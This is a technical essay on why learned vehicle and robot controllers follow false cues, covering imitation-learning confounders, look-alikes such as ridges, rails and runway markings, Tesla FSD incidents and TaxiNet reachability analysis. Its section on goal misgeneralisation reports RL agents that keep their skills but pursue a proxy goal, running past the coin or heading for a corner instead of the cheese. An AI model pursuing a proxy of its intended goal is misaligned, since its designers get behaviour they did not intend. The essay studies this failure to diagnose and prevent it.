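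A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. In most scenarios, the best results came from only 10 hours. More hours of ordinary driving do not weaken the link between zero speed and no throttle.

Their remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This encourages it to use visual information related to speed, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light, and to depend less on the speedometer. In a new town with new weather, success on empty roads rose from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic it went from 54% to 56%, which is within the variation between runs, and in dense traffic it rose from 13% to 24%. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

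### When the expert knew more than the camera shows

Unlike in the examples so far, the reason for the expert's action is sometimes missing from the input. Suppose a driver slows down on winter mornings because the car's thermometer warns of ice. The camera doesn't record the temperature, but it does record the long shadows of a low sun. A policy trained on these recordings may learn to slow down for long shadows, and then do so on a warm summer evening but not on an icy, overcast day. The winter morning is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the policy's input and the expert's actions.

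In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish factors the expert could see, such as the thermometer reading, from noise that neither the expert nor the policy could see, such as a gust of wind. A policy should try to infer what the expert saw, perhaps from earlier observations, but should not imitate the effects of noise.

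To handle noise, several researchers have borrowed instrumental variables, a method from economics. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains it with airline tickets. Prices and sales both surge in the holidays, so a program might estimate that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs, the instrument in this example, also change ticket prices but have nothing to do with how many people want to fly. If the program uses only the price changes that come from fuel costs, it can estimate the true effect of price.

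The same idea works for a drone that a pilot is keeping on a straight line. For each metre the drone is to the right, the pilot moves it left at half a metre per second. The log records the drone's actual sideways velocity *a* as the expert's action, so it also includes the push *u* from a gust. The same gust has already moved the drone, so its present offset *x* is its offset *z* from before the gust plus *u*:

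$$x = z + u, \qquad a = -0.5\,x + u$$

Let *z* and *u* be independent and equally variable. Ordinary imitation fits a line to *a* against *x*, and its slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,a)}{\mathrm{var}(x)} = -0.5 + \frac{\mathrm{var}(u)}{\mathrm{var}(z)+\mathrm{var}(u)} = 0$$

so the policy learns not to correct at all. The earlier offset *z* can serve as an instrument, because it affects the present offset but has nothing to do with the gust. The slope then becomes

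$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,a)}{\mathrm{cov}(z,x)} = -0.5$$

which is the pilot's actual rule. If the wind blows steadily throughout the flight, however, it has affected the earlier offset too, and *z* no longer works.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) applied this method to noise that affects several successive actions. Their two algorithms, one of which needs only recorded data, compared favourably with behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks. Shao and colleagues likewise use earlier parts of each recording as instruments. It is hard to know whether an instrument is valid, and in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test of validity. These experiments don't show that the method can find an instrument in camera images.

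*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) takes another approach, which is to select the inputs the policy may use. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" walks through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, the compass readings correlate with the expert's turns, partly because the wind affects both. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the ant into walls. In a second task, a humanoid robot walks through a maze during earth tremors that disturb a vibration sensor.

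Their method starts from a diagram of what influences what. It excludes the disturbed sensor and gives the policy a short window of recent values from the other inputs. The success rates, measured after the wind or tremors had changed, were:

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning, all sensors | Behaviour cloning, selected inputs | Best method with selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 88% | 0% | 78% | 91% |
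| Ant, large maze | 56% | 0% | 40% | 59% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 34% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

The two best methods in the last column are new algorithms that also learn from their own attempts. They cope better with long mazes, where behaviour cloning drifts off the expert's path. The advantage of selecting inputs is very clear for the ant, but in the large humanoid maze it is within the margin of error. The policies with selected inputs also received recent history that the others did not, so the advantage may not come from input selection alone.

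Before the wind changed, policies with and without the compass performed about equally well, and some did better with it. Even closed-loop tests therefore miss a hidden confounder if they are run under the training conditions. The method of Tagor and colleagues also requires someone to draw the diagram correctly. An engineer who already knows that the wind disturbs the compass has solved much of the problem. The inputs were sensor readings with known meanings, and extending the method to images remains future work.

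### When the reward does not separate the goal from its place

In reinforcement learning, a reward can leave the target as ambiguous as an expert's demonstrations can. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

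The agent could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so moving right is the better explanation. But the agent also had a "critic", a part that estimates future reward during training, and its estimate was highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who looked only at the critic would have misunderstood the agent's behaviour.

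The maze experiments gave similar results. A simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, the goal was a yellow line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Here the false cue was visual, and the agent followed colour over shape, as the robot policies of Qi and colleagues did. The training reward fitted "yellow thing" and "line" equally well, so whether the gem was "wrong" depends on what the designer meant.

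Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If it gets stuck or wanders about, that is a failure of capability. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations for a path τ through the environment. The first averages over possible goals *R* and the second over fixed rules *d* that map observations to moves, each weighted by a prior probability η:

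$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average than the second. The team checked this definition on scripted paths in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

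A simple success count can blur the distinction between what an agent prefers and what it is capable of. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour in a smaller maze, where even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. The study therefore measured preference and capability separately. The distinction matters for a vehicle because smooth, collision-free driving is no evidence that the policy is following the right road.

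A little variety in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level.

The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its own version of the cheese maze, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough. The paper also proves why rare exceptions may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of levels, a policy that always goes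 to the corner loses at most α in average return, or 0.01 when 1% of levels are exceptions. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average return can therefore settle on that policy whenever α ≤ ε. The proof shows that this failure is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable return. A level with the cheese far from the corner has high regret for a policy that ignores the cheese, so they choose it more often. In the corner maze, this prevented the failure even when only 1% of the original levels were exceptions. When none were, it worked only if the method could edit a level in ways that moved the cheese out of the corner.

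## Why unfamiliar scenes contain convincing look-alikes

A look-alike, unlike a grass verge or a brake lamp, can mislead a policy that never encountered it in training. For example, a policy can mistake a mountain ridge for the horizon if the ridge has the visual features the policy learned to use to identify the horizon.

### How a network handles something new

The first layers of an image network compare small patches with learned patterns. A simple edge detector, for example, subtracts the brightness just below a point from the brightness just above it. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a sky of 200 above either a field or a rock face of 80 gives a response of 120. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas and could learn to separate rock from fields, but ignoring the difference never caused an error on training flights over plains.

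The network also has to produce an output for every image. TrailNet, the trail-following network, divides a total probability of 1 between left, straight and right even when no trail is in view, and a steering network always returns an angle. Engineers can add an output for "no trail here", but then they need training examples of things that aren't trails, and no collection of those is complete.

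A network can assign a high probability to a look-alike even in an unfamiliar scene, as the road-edge classifier from the discussion of shortcut learning shows. Its score is *s* = 2*x* + 2.94*c*, where *x* is the sharpness of an edge and *c* is 1 if there is grass and −1 if there is not. The probability that the patch contains the road's edge is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). An ordinary grassy edge, with *x* = 1 and *c* = 1, gets 99.3%. Suppose the car then enters a car park with a bright steel drain running across the asphalt. There is no grass, but the drain's edge is much sharper than most road edges, with *x* = 4, so the score is 5.06 and the probability is 99.4%. Fewer than one training patch in a thousand was that sharp, yet the classifier assigns the drain a slightly higher probability than it assigns the ordinary road edge.

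Bayes' rule shows where the information about familiarity goes:

$$p(\text{edge}\mid x,c)=\frac{p(x,c\mid \text{edge})\,p(\text{edge})}{p(x,c\mid \text{edge})\,p(\text{edge})+p(x,c\mid \text{no edge})\,p(\text{no edge})}$$

The denominator is how often such a patch appears in training overall, which would show that the drain is unusual. Dividing by it removes that information, so the answer would be the same if both terms were a million times smaller. The confidence measures which of the two labels fits better, even if both fit badly. Some networks do become less certain on strange images, but this kind of training doesn't require them to.

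### DroNet and line-like patterns

Relying on local evidence also has advantages, as an early drone controller from Zurich showed. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained *DroNet*, a small network, to fly through city streets without using any drone footage. It learned to steer from more than 70,000 public images recorded in cars, and to estimate the risk of collision from about 32,000 images the team filmed from bicycle handlebars. Its input was a single 200 × 200 pixel greyscale image.

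The team then calculated which parts of an image most affected the steering. Across two street scenes, one indoor car park and one corridor, these were mostly "line-like" patterns that roughly indicated the direction of travel. This explains why the drone could fly indoors, even though the network had never trained on a corridor. It covered 50 metres on average in the car park before it stopped or collided, and 27 metres in the corridor, while a drone that flew straight ahead covered 18 and 5 metres. The line where a wall meets the floor looks like a kerb, and following it works because it happens to run alongside free space.

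The same habit is useless where there are no suitable lines. The drone failed in a forest without a visible path, but did better in one with a clear path. In open spaces and at intersections, it usually headed off in a random direction. Loquercio and colleagues consider this a strength, because a rival policy designed only to avoid collisions became shaky and uncontrolled there. But we would expect a random direction from a network that has to output an angle when the image doesn't favour any.

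DroNet's other output, the "probability" of collision *p*, could not have warned of a misleading line. It set the speed *v* by the rule

$$v_k = 0.3\,v_{k-1} + 0.7\,(1-p_k)\,V_{\max}$$

where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the top speed and *k* counts the frames. With a steady *p* of 0.1, the drone settles at 90% of top speed. A long drainage ditch with nothing in the way would presumably give a low *p*, so the drone could follow the ditch at nearly full speed. The team acknowledged that *p* is not strictly a probability, and proposed adding a measure of uncertainty that could switch the drone to a safety mode.

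Unlike these drone flights, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* tested deliberately misleading lines. Boloor, He and colleagues painted black lines resembling tyre marks on the road in a driving simulation. On some right-hand bends, the lines made a network trained by imitation steer sharply left. Its internal activity resembled its activity on left-hand bends, and the team concluded that it had partly mistaken the lines for a barrier common on those bends. A look-alike can therefore resemble something other than the road that called for a particular command in training. Because the team searched for the most harmful lines, the experiment provides little evidence of how often real tyre marks mislead a car, and driving on straight roads was fairly robust even to these lines.

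### What a ridge shares with a horizon

The example of an aircraft banking to match a ridge is hypothetical, but the geometry is real and shows how closely a ridge can resemble the horizon.

de Croon and De Wagter (2018), in *Learning What's Above and What's Below*, start from an observation by the psychologist James Gibson, that the horizon crosses every object standing on the ground at the height of the observer's eye. If a tree reaches above the horizon line in a drone's camera, it is taller than the drone's present altitude, and a drone that flies level towards it will hit it. Flat ground never rises above the line. A ridge that towers over an aircraft is therefore a dangerous thing to confuse with a horizon, because its upper edge is the top of an obstacle.

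In the image, however, its slope gives no sign of this. Suppose that the aircraft is level and its forward camera has a focal length of *f* pixels. A point at distance *d* ahead, *X* to the side and *H* above the aircraft appears *fX*/*d* pixels from the centre of the image and *fH*/*d* pixels above the true horizon. If the crest of a ridge climbs 500 metres over 3 kilometres and the camera faces it squarely, its slope in the image is

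$$\frac{f\cdot 500/d}{f\cdot 3000/d}=\frac{1}{6}$$

The distance cancels out, so a program that fits a line to the crest would calculate the same bank angle whether the ridge is 5 or 20 kilometres away. From farther away, though, the ridge fills less of the image, and other parts of the skyline may affect the result more than the ridge does.

The ridge's angle above the true horizon changes as the aircraft moves, which distinguishes the two. If the crest is 600 metres above the aircraft and 6 kilometres ahead, it appears 5.7 degrees above the true horizon. After another 3 kilometres of level flight, the angle grows to 11.3 degrees. If the aircraft instead climbs 300 metres without getting closer, the angle shrinks to 2.9 degrees. The true horizon stays at eye height throughout, apart from a small effect of the Earth's curvature. A policy would need several frames and some knowledge of the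 aircraft's movement to use this difference. Banking the aircraft doesn't help, because the ridge and the horizon tilt by the same angle in the image.

A ridge could also pass for a road edge or a trail, but less easily:

| Target | What a ridge shares with it | What a ridge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | A long edge across the image, with bright sky above and darker land below; it tilts when the aircraft banks | A right angle to gravity; a constant position at eye height |
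| Road edge | A long, gently bending boundary between two textures | A place on the ground in front of the vehicle; a second edge that converges with it in the distance |
| Trail, for a drone flying above the crest | A narrow strip running ahead, often paler than the slopes beside it | Worn ground; a surface that someone can actually walk along |

Of the three mistakes, taking something else for a road edge is probably the least likely, because road edges usually appear in the lower half of a car's camera image and a network can learn to use that position. A bare crest seen from above is harder to tell from a trail, particularly in a greyscale image like DroNet's, and some crests do have trails.

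Colour and texture would help to separate rock from fields, but they have limits. de Croon and De Wagter trained a classifier to decide from the colour and texture around each pixel whether it lay above or below the horizon. They did not need to label the images by hand, because the drone's or car's motion sensors measure its attitude, which determines where the horizon line should be. On one recorded street drive, the classifier was right for 98% of pixels, but it had been trained on 90% of the images from that drive, which showed the same buildings and trees.

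They aimed to use the classifier's uncertainty to find obstacles. Things that stick up through the horizon appear on both sides of it, so the classifier should be uncertain about them. In an indoor flight arena, this worked for the real obstacles, but the classifier was also uncertain about a strip of black artificial grass on the floor, which looked like the black curtains around the arena. In the mountains, the same method ought to make a classifier uncertain about rock, which is a useful warning, but only if it was trained there. A classifier trained over plains would probably show little uncertainty in classifying whatever lies under a bright sky as below the horizon.

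Human pilots make a similar mistake, known as the false-horizon illusion. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns that sloping cloud formations, or ground lights and stars on a dark night, can lead a pilot to align the aircraft with something other than the true horizon. The ambiguity therefore comes partly from the scene rather than the network. But pilots mostly make this mistake when darkness or cloud hides the real horizon. A network that has seen only plains could make it even in clear weather, by following a mountain ridge that a pilot would recognize.

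### When a whole place looks like the goal

A look-alike can also be an entire scene. The third-floor landing of a hotel may look just like the fourth-floor landing, so a robot can't tell from a single photograph which floor it is on. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing. Unlike in the ridge case, the robot may recognise everything in the image correctly and still be wrong about which floor it is on.

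Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025), in *VLD*, counted how often this kind of error makes a navigation system fail. Their simulated robot receives a photograph taken at its goal. A network compares the photograph with the current camera image and estimates how many steps of about 25 centimetres separate them, up to a maximum of 100. The network learned to do this from about 3,000 hours of video, using the number of frames between two images as the correct answer, so the video needed no human labelling. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, moves the robot to reduce the estimate. The policy also receives information about obstacles and the robot's own movement, but the estimate is its only information about the goal.

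The robot reached its goal in 58.7% of episodes in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings, and in 76.2% in another collection called Gibson. The failures were of three kinds:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures, HM3D | Share of failures, Gibson |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 71% | 62% |
| Stopped at a near match | 28% | 29% |
| Uninformative goal photograph | 1% | 9% |

In a near match, the robot stopped at a view that looked deceptively like the goal photograph, although it had not reached the goal. Given the success rates, near matches ended about 12% of all episodes in HM3D and 7% in Gibson. Some of these were not cases of aliasing, because the robot was looking at the right object from the wrong side. The benchmark counted them as failures because the robot had not reached the required spot. Aliasing probably also contributed to the time-outs, since Milikic and colleagues report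 that most of the robots that timed out got stuck exploring areas that looked similar to the right one.

The network's training makes near matches likely. In about one in twenty training steps, it received pairs of images from different recordings, labelled with the maximum distance. Two random recordings rarely contain nearly identical views, so almost every close match in training presumably came from the same place. Visual similarity was therefore a very good sign that two views were close together. That rule fails in a hotel with four identical landings, where three of the four matching views are in the wrong place.

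Those mixed pairs did teach the network to separate places that look different. For an ordinary kitchen paired with the inside of a spaceship, the network estimated a distance of 102 steps, with a confidence close to 1. A version trained without mixed pairs estimated 50, the middle of the range, with a confidence of 0.13. The first network's confidence was justified, but it can't have come from familiarity with spaceships, which must be rare in videos of city walks and scanned homes. The confidence is a prediction of how accurate the distance estimate is. Passing it to the policy did not help either. Success fell from 58.7% to 52.1% in HM3D and from 76.2% to 68.2% in Gibson.

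Views that don't include the goal contain little information about where it is. In another test, the network had to pick which of two viewpoints was closer to a goal visible from neither. It was right for 65% of pairs when one viewpoint was in the goal's room and the other outside, and for 53% when both were outside, where guessing would give 50%. A person shown single photographs of an unfamiliar building might not do much better, but someone walking through it would remember having come up one flight of stairs. Milikic and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory or a map of the places it has visited, mainly to prevent time-outs. Large pretrained navigation models also have to cope with similar-looking places.

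A robot can stop too early without having seen a look-alike. In 25 trials on a real wheeled robot, the system reached its goal 22 times. A competing network that processes the goal photograph directly reached the goal 15 times, and it often stopped far from the first goal with nothing resembling it in view. Milikic and colleagues suspect that differences between simulated and real images affected the network's perception or its decision to stop.

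### Lane markings and traffic lights

Accidents on real roads are much harder to explain than simulated failures, because investigators usually know what the car did but not which part of the image its software acted on.

A look-alike may have contributed to the fatal crash of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The car's Autopilot was following a motorway lane when it steered left into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp, and the car hit the barrier at the end. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot steered into the gore because of system limitations, and that the driver did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the software. A gore has a painted line on each side, much like a lane, so a look-alike is a natural explanation for the steering error, but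 the board's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A green traffic light for the neighbouring lane has the right shape, colour and height, and is a false cue only because it does not apply to this car. To recognise that, the controller has to use the light's position relative to the lanes as well as its appearance. A stop sign pictured in an advertisement poses the same problem.

Complaints about Tesla's current software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), include errors that look-alikes might have caused. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but a driver has to supervise it at all times. According to Carrier Management (2025), a driver in Houston complained that it went through red lights and stopped at green ones. The software could have read the signal for another lane, confused the colours or reacted to an old image, and the complaint isn't enough to determine which.

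The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. The two most common types were driving into an intersection against a red light and moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, a car on FSD entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop, so their software probably had not missed the intersection.

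Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable, and understood that Tesla had since taken action there. Repeated errors in one place suggest that something about the place caused them, which could be a look-alike, the position of the lights, or a mistake in the map.

### Railway tracks and railway crossings

Reports about Teslas and trains often group two errors together. In one, the car drives onto the tracks as if they were a road. In the other, it follows the correct road but does not wait at a crossing. Only the first error would normally involve something that looks like the road.

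The clearest report of a car driving onto the tracks comes from eastern Pennsylvania. In 2025 a train hit a Tesla there after FSD had steered it onto the rails, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train*. Tracks do resemble a road in some respects. They have two parallel edges that converge in the distance, they bend gently, and at a crossing they lie level with the asphalt. A camera could tell them apart by their width. On flat ground, two parallel lines a distance *W* apart appear

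$$w = \frac{W\,y}{h}$$

pixels apart in the image row *y* pixels below the horizon, where *h* is the height of the camera. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, standard rails, which are 1.435 metres apart, are about 103 pixels apart in the row 100 pixels below the horizon. The edges of a lane 3.5 metres wide are 250 pixels apart in the same row. A network that responds to any pair of converging lines would accept both. Even one that had learned to check the width might accept the gravel bed under the rails, which is roughly as wide as a lane.

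This makes a look-alike a plausible cause in Pennsylvania, but nobody has confirmed it. The car may instead have turned a few metres too early because its map or position estimate was slightly wrong, in which case the error did not come from the image.

Failures to stop at crossings are more numerous. In September 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to formally investigate them. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), cites an NBC News report in which at least six owners described crashes or near-collisions at or near train tracks while FSD was on. In one Ohio case, the car drove through a crossing arm although the warning lights had been flashing for several seconds. NHTSA had already raised the problem with Tesla, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Electrek later wrote that NBC had found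 more than 40 such reports on social media. These come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they can't show how often FSD fails at crossings.

The crossing incidents may have different causes. In March 2026, near West Covina in California, a Tesla on FSD drove through a crossing arm at 23 mph, which would fit a failure to detect the arm. In Texas a few weeks later, an owner said his car had stopped at a lowered arm, with a train in the distance, and then suddenly accelerated. He pressed the accelerator to get across before the train arrived. Electrek blames a perception system that can't reliably detect a bright barrier, but the Texas car probably detected something, since it stopped. The error may have been in a later decision, or the software may have lost track of the arm while waiting.

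*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports another such incident in August 2026, this time with the newest version of the software. The car approached a crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and the train in view. It slowed down, then tried to cross, and the driver braked. In the release notes for an earlier build of that version, Tesla had promised better handling of rare objects that extend or lean into the car's path. None of these accounts identifies a false cue. The software may have missed the signals, or detected them and misjudged what to do, and either error could occur without it mistaking something else in the image for the target.

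NHTSA's investigation covers railway crossings as well as intersections. In December 2025, the agency counted 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports from manufacturers, and asked Tesla to explain them (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Its definition of the suspected defect includes violations of signals, signs and markings at these crossings, but does not specifically mention driving along the tracks.

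The investigation still appears to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described it as only one step away from a formal demand for a recall, but NHTSA's papers on the investigation don't support this. That description may come from confusion with the separate investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust, which moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

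NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash in the traffic-violation investigation, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should list how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. This could show whether the software mistook another light for the car's own or classified the right light correctly but proceeded anyway.

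## What the control loop does with a false cue

How far a false cue takes a vehicle off course depends on the control loop. Feedback reduces the difference between the vehicle's intended position and the network's estimate of its position. It does not use the true position, so a well-designed controller follows a false line as accurately as a real one.

### A taxiing aircraft and a line 6 metres off

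Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway, as described in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Other researchers have trained their own versions. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulate a Cessna 208B that taxis along a runway at a constant 5 m/s with a virtual camera on its right wing. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. The aircraft moves according to

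$$\dot p = v\sin h,\qquad \dot y = v\cos h,\qquad \dot h = u$$

where *p* is the true cross-track error, *y* the distance along the runway, *h* the true heading error and *v* the speed. A dot means a rate of change. A hand-written rule, which goes back to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), sets the turn rate *u* from the two estimates, marked with hats:

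$$u=\tan(-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat h)$$

The expression in brackets is in degrees, and its tangent gives the turn rate in radians per second. If the aircraft is one metre to the right of the centreline and points straight along the runway, it turns left at about 0.74 degrees per second. Once it is heading 1.7 degrees towards the line, the heading term cancels the offset term and the turn stops. As the offset shrinks, the heading term brings the aircraft back parallel to the line.

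Suppose a painted marking runs parallel to the centreline, 6 metres to its right, and the network mistakes it for the centreline. The position estimate becomes *p* − 6, while the heading estimate stays correct. The aircraft settles where both estimates are zero, which is 6 metres to the right of the true centreline. If it starts on the true centreline, the small-angle solution puts it 1.3 metres from the false line after 10 seconds and 0.3 metres after 15. The runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft settles 4 metres from the edge. In the log, the estimated error would fall smoothly to zero, just as in a successful run.

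Better tuning does not help. Let the network's position estimate be wrong by a constant *e*<sub>p</sub> metres and its heading estimate by a constant *e*<sub>h</sub> degrees. When the aircraft has settled, it points straight along the runway, so the true heading error is zero and the steering rule gives

$$p = -e_p-\frac{0.44}{0.74}\,e_h$$

A heading error of 5 degrees therefore moves the resting point by about 3 metres. Engineers can reduce this shift by making the controller respond more strongly to position. But a position error moves the resting point by the full amount of the error, whatever the two constants are, and a faster controller only reaches the false line sooner.

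However, the duration of the error matters a great deal. If the marking causes a network error that lasts only one second, the aircraft strays about 0.6 metres at most and then returns. Feedback removes the effects of brief errors quite well but can't remove a persistent error.

A marking that isn't parallel to the centreline is more dangerous. If it starts 6 metres to the side and runs outwards at 3 degrees, an aircraft that follows it reaches the runway edge after another 76 metres, or about 15 seconds.

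Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). An aircraft 6 metres from the centreline is still on the runway but breaks this requirement. In the same project, an artificial tyre mark drawn on the simulated runway had a negligible effect on Boeing's network, so these networks do not follow every dark or bright line.

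### Which starting positions end off the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched systematically for the situations in which TaxiNet steers the Cessna off the runway. They computed its backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft eventually enters a forbidden region. A state here consists of the position across the runway, the position along it and the heading. Each starting state gets a value, the smallest distance to the runway edge at any time *t* on the path that follows:

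$$V=\min_{t}\,\bigl(10-|p(t)|\bigr)$$

If *V* is zero or negative, the aircraft reaches the edge and the starting state belongs to the tube. An aircraft that settles on a false line 6 metres off has a *V* of up to 4 and counts as safe, so the tube covers only the most serious consequences of a false cue.

The method works because this policy has no memory. In a fixed environment, the state determines the image, and the image determines the command. Chakraborty and Bansal sampled each of the three state dimensions at 101 points, which gives about a million states. For each state, they rendered the image in the flight simulator X-Plane, ran the network and stored the command. They then calculated each state's value by dynamic programming, which reuses the result for one state when calculating the states that lead to it. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating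 a separate run from every state would have taken 67.5 days.

Repeating the calculation with an imaginary network that always knows the true position and heading isolates the real network's contribution. Even this ideal system leaves the runway from some states, because an aircraft that is close to the edge and pointing outwards can't turn in time. The tube for the real network contains all of those states and others, so errors in perception cause the additional failures, most of which are near the edges of the runway.

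One group of failures did not fit that pattern. For aircraft starting 110 metres along the runway, the tube was unusually large on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and saw from its images that the network had confused a side marking with the centreline. The aircraft steered towards the marking and off the runway. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch and repeated the simulation from the same state, the aircraft completed its task. The patch changed little else, so this is strong evidence that the marking caused the failure, though only for one starting state.

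Darkness had the same effect as the patch. At 9 p.m. the marking was too dim to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the state that had led to failure in the morning. When the team pasted the brighter morning version of the marking into the night image, the error in the position estimate grew with the marking's brightness. But darkness also caused failures. From a state near the left edge, 190 metres along the runway, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

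Chakraborty and colleagues later trained a detector for such failures and extended the analysis to evenings and overcast skies. In the evening the aircraft's shadow falls on the runway in view of the camera, but it had no significant effect. Clouds made little difference either, probably because the software averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the marking. In a random search, Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 simulated runs to find one failure of this kind.

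*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) analyses the same steering rule without using images. It assumes that the estimates can be wrong by any amount up to a fixed bound, and that the errors can change from moment to moment in the most harmful way. An aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of those on a set of test images. If the bounds are widened to cover 99.7%, the guarantee fails for the original rule but holds for some other choices of the two constants. Tuning can therefore give some protection against errors of limited size. It can also do harm, since a controller that responded too strongly to position over-corrected and left the runway.

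The excluded 0.32% is about one image in 300. The aircraft would barely react to such errors if they were scattered at random, but a marking that misleads the network causes errors in one image after another for as long as it stays in view.

### Banking to match a ridge

If the controller mistakes a ridge for the horizon, even a constant error takes the aircraft further and further off course. Suppose a small aircraft is flying level at 15 m/s and the line it takes for the horizon rises to the right at 8 degrees. The controller rolls the aircraft left until the line looks flat. The aircraft is then banked at 8 degrees, but the controller estimates its bank as zero.

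A banked aircraft turns, because its lift points partly sideways. In a coordinated turn at constant height, where the aircraft does not slip sideways, the vertical part of the lift balances the weight and the horizontal part bends the path into a circle. Rogers (2001), in *Turning Performance*, divides one of these conditions by the other to get the radius *R*, and Aerodynamics4Students' *Aircraft Performance* gives the matching turn rate ω:

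$$R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\varphi}=\frac{15^2}{9.81\times 0.1405}\approx 163\ \text{m}$$

$$\omega=\frac{g\tan\varphi}{V}\approx 0.092\ \text{rad/s}\approx 5.3^\circ\ \text{per second}$$

Here *V* is the speed, φ the bank angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not depend on the aircraft's weight or shape. A full circle would take about 68 seconds. At 30 m/s the radius would be four times as large and the turn rate would be halved.

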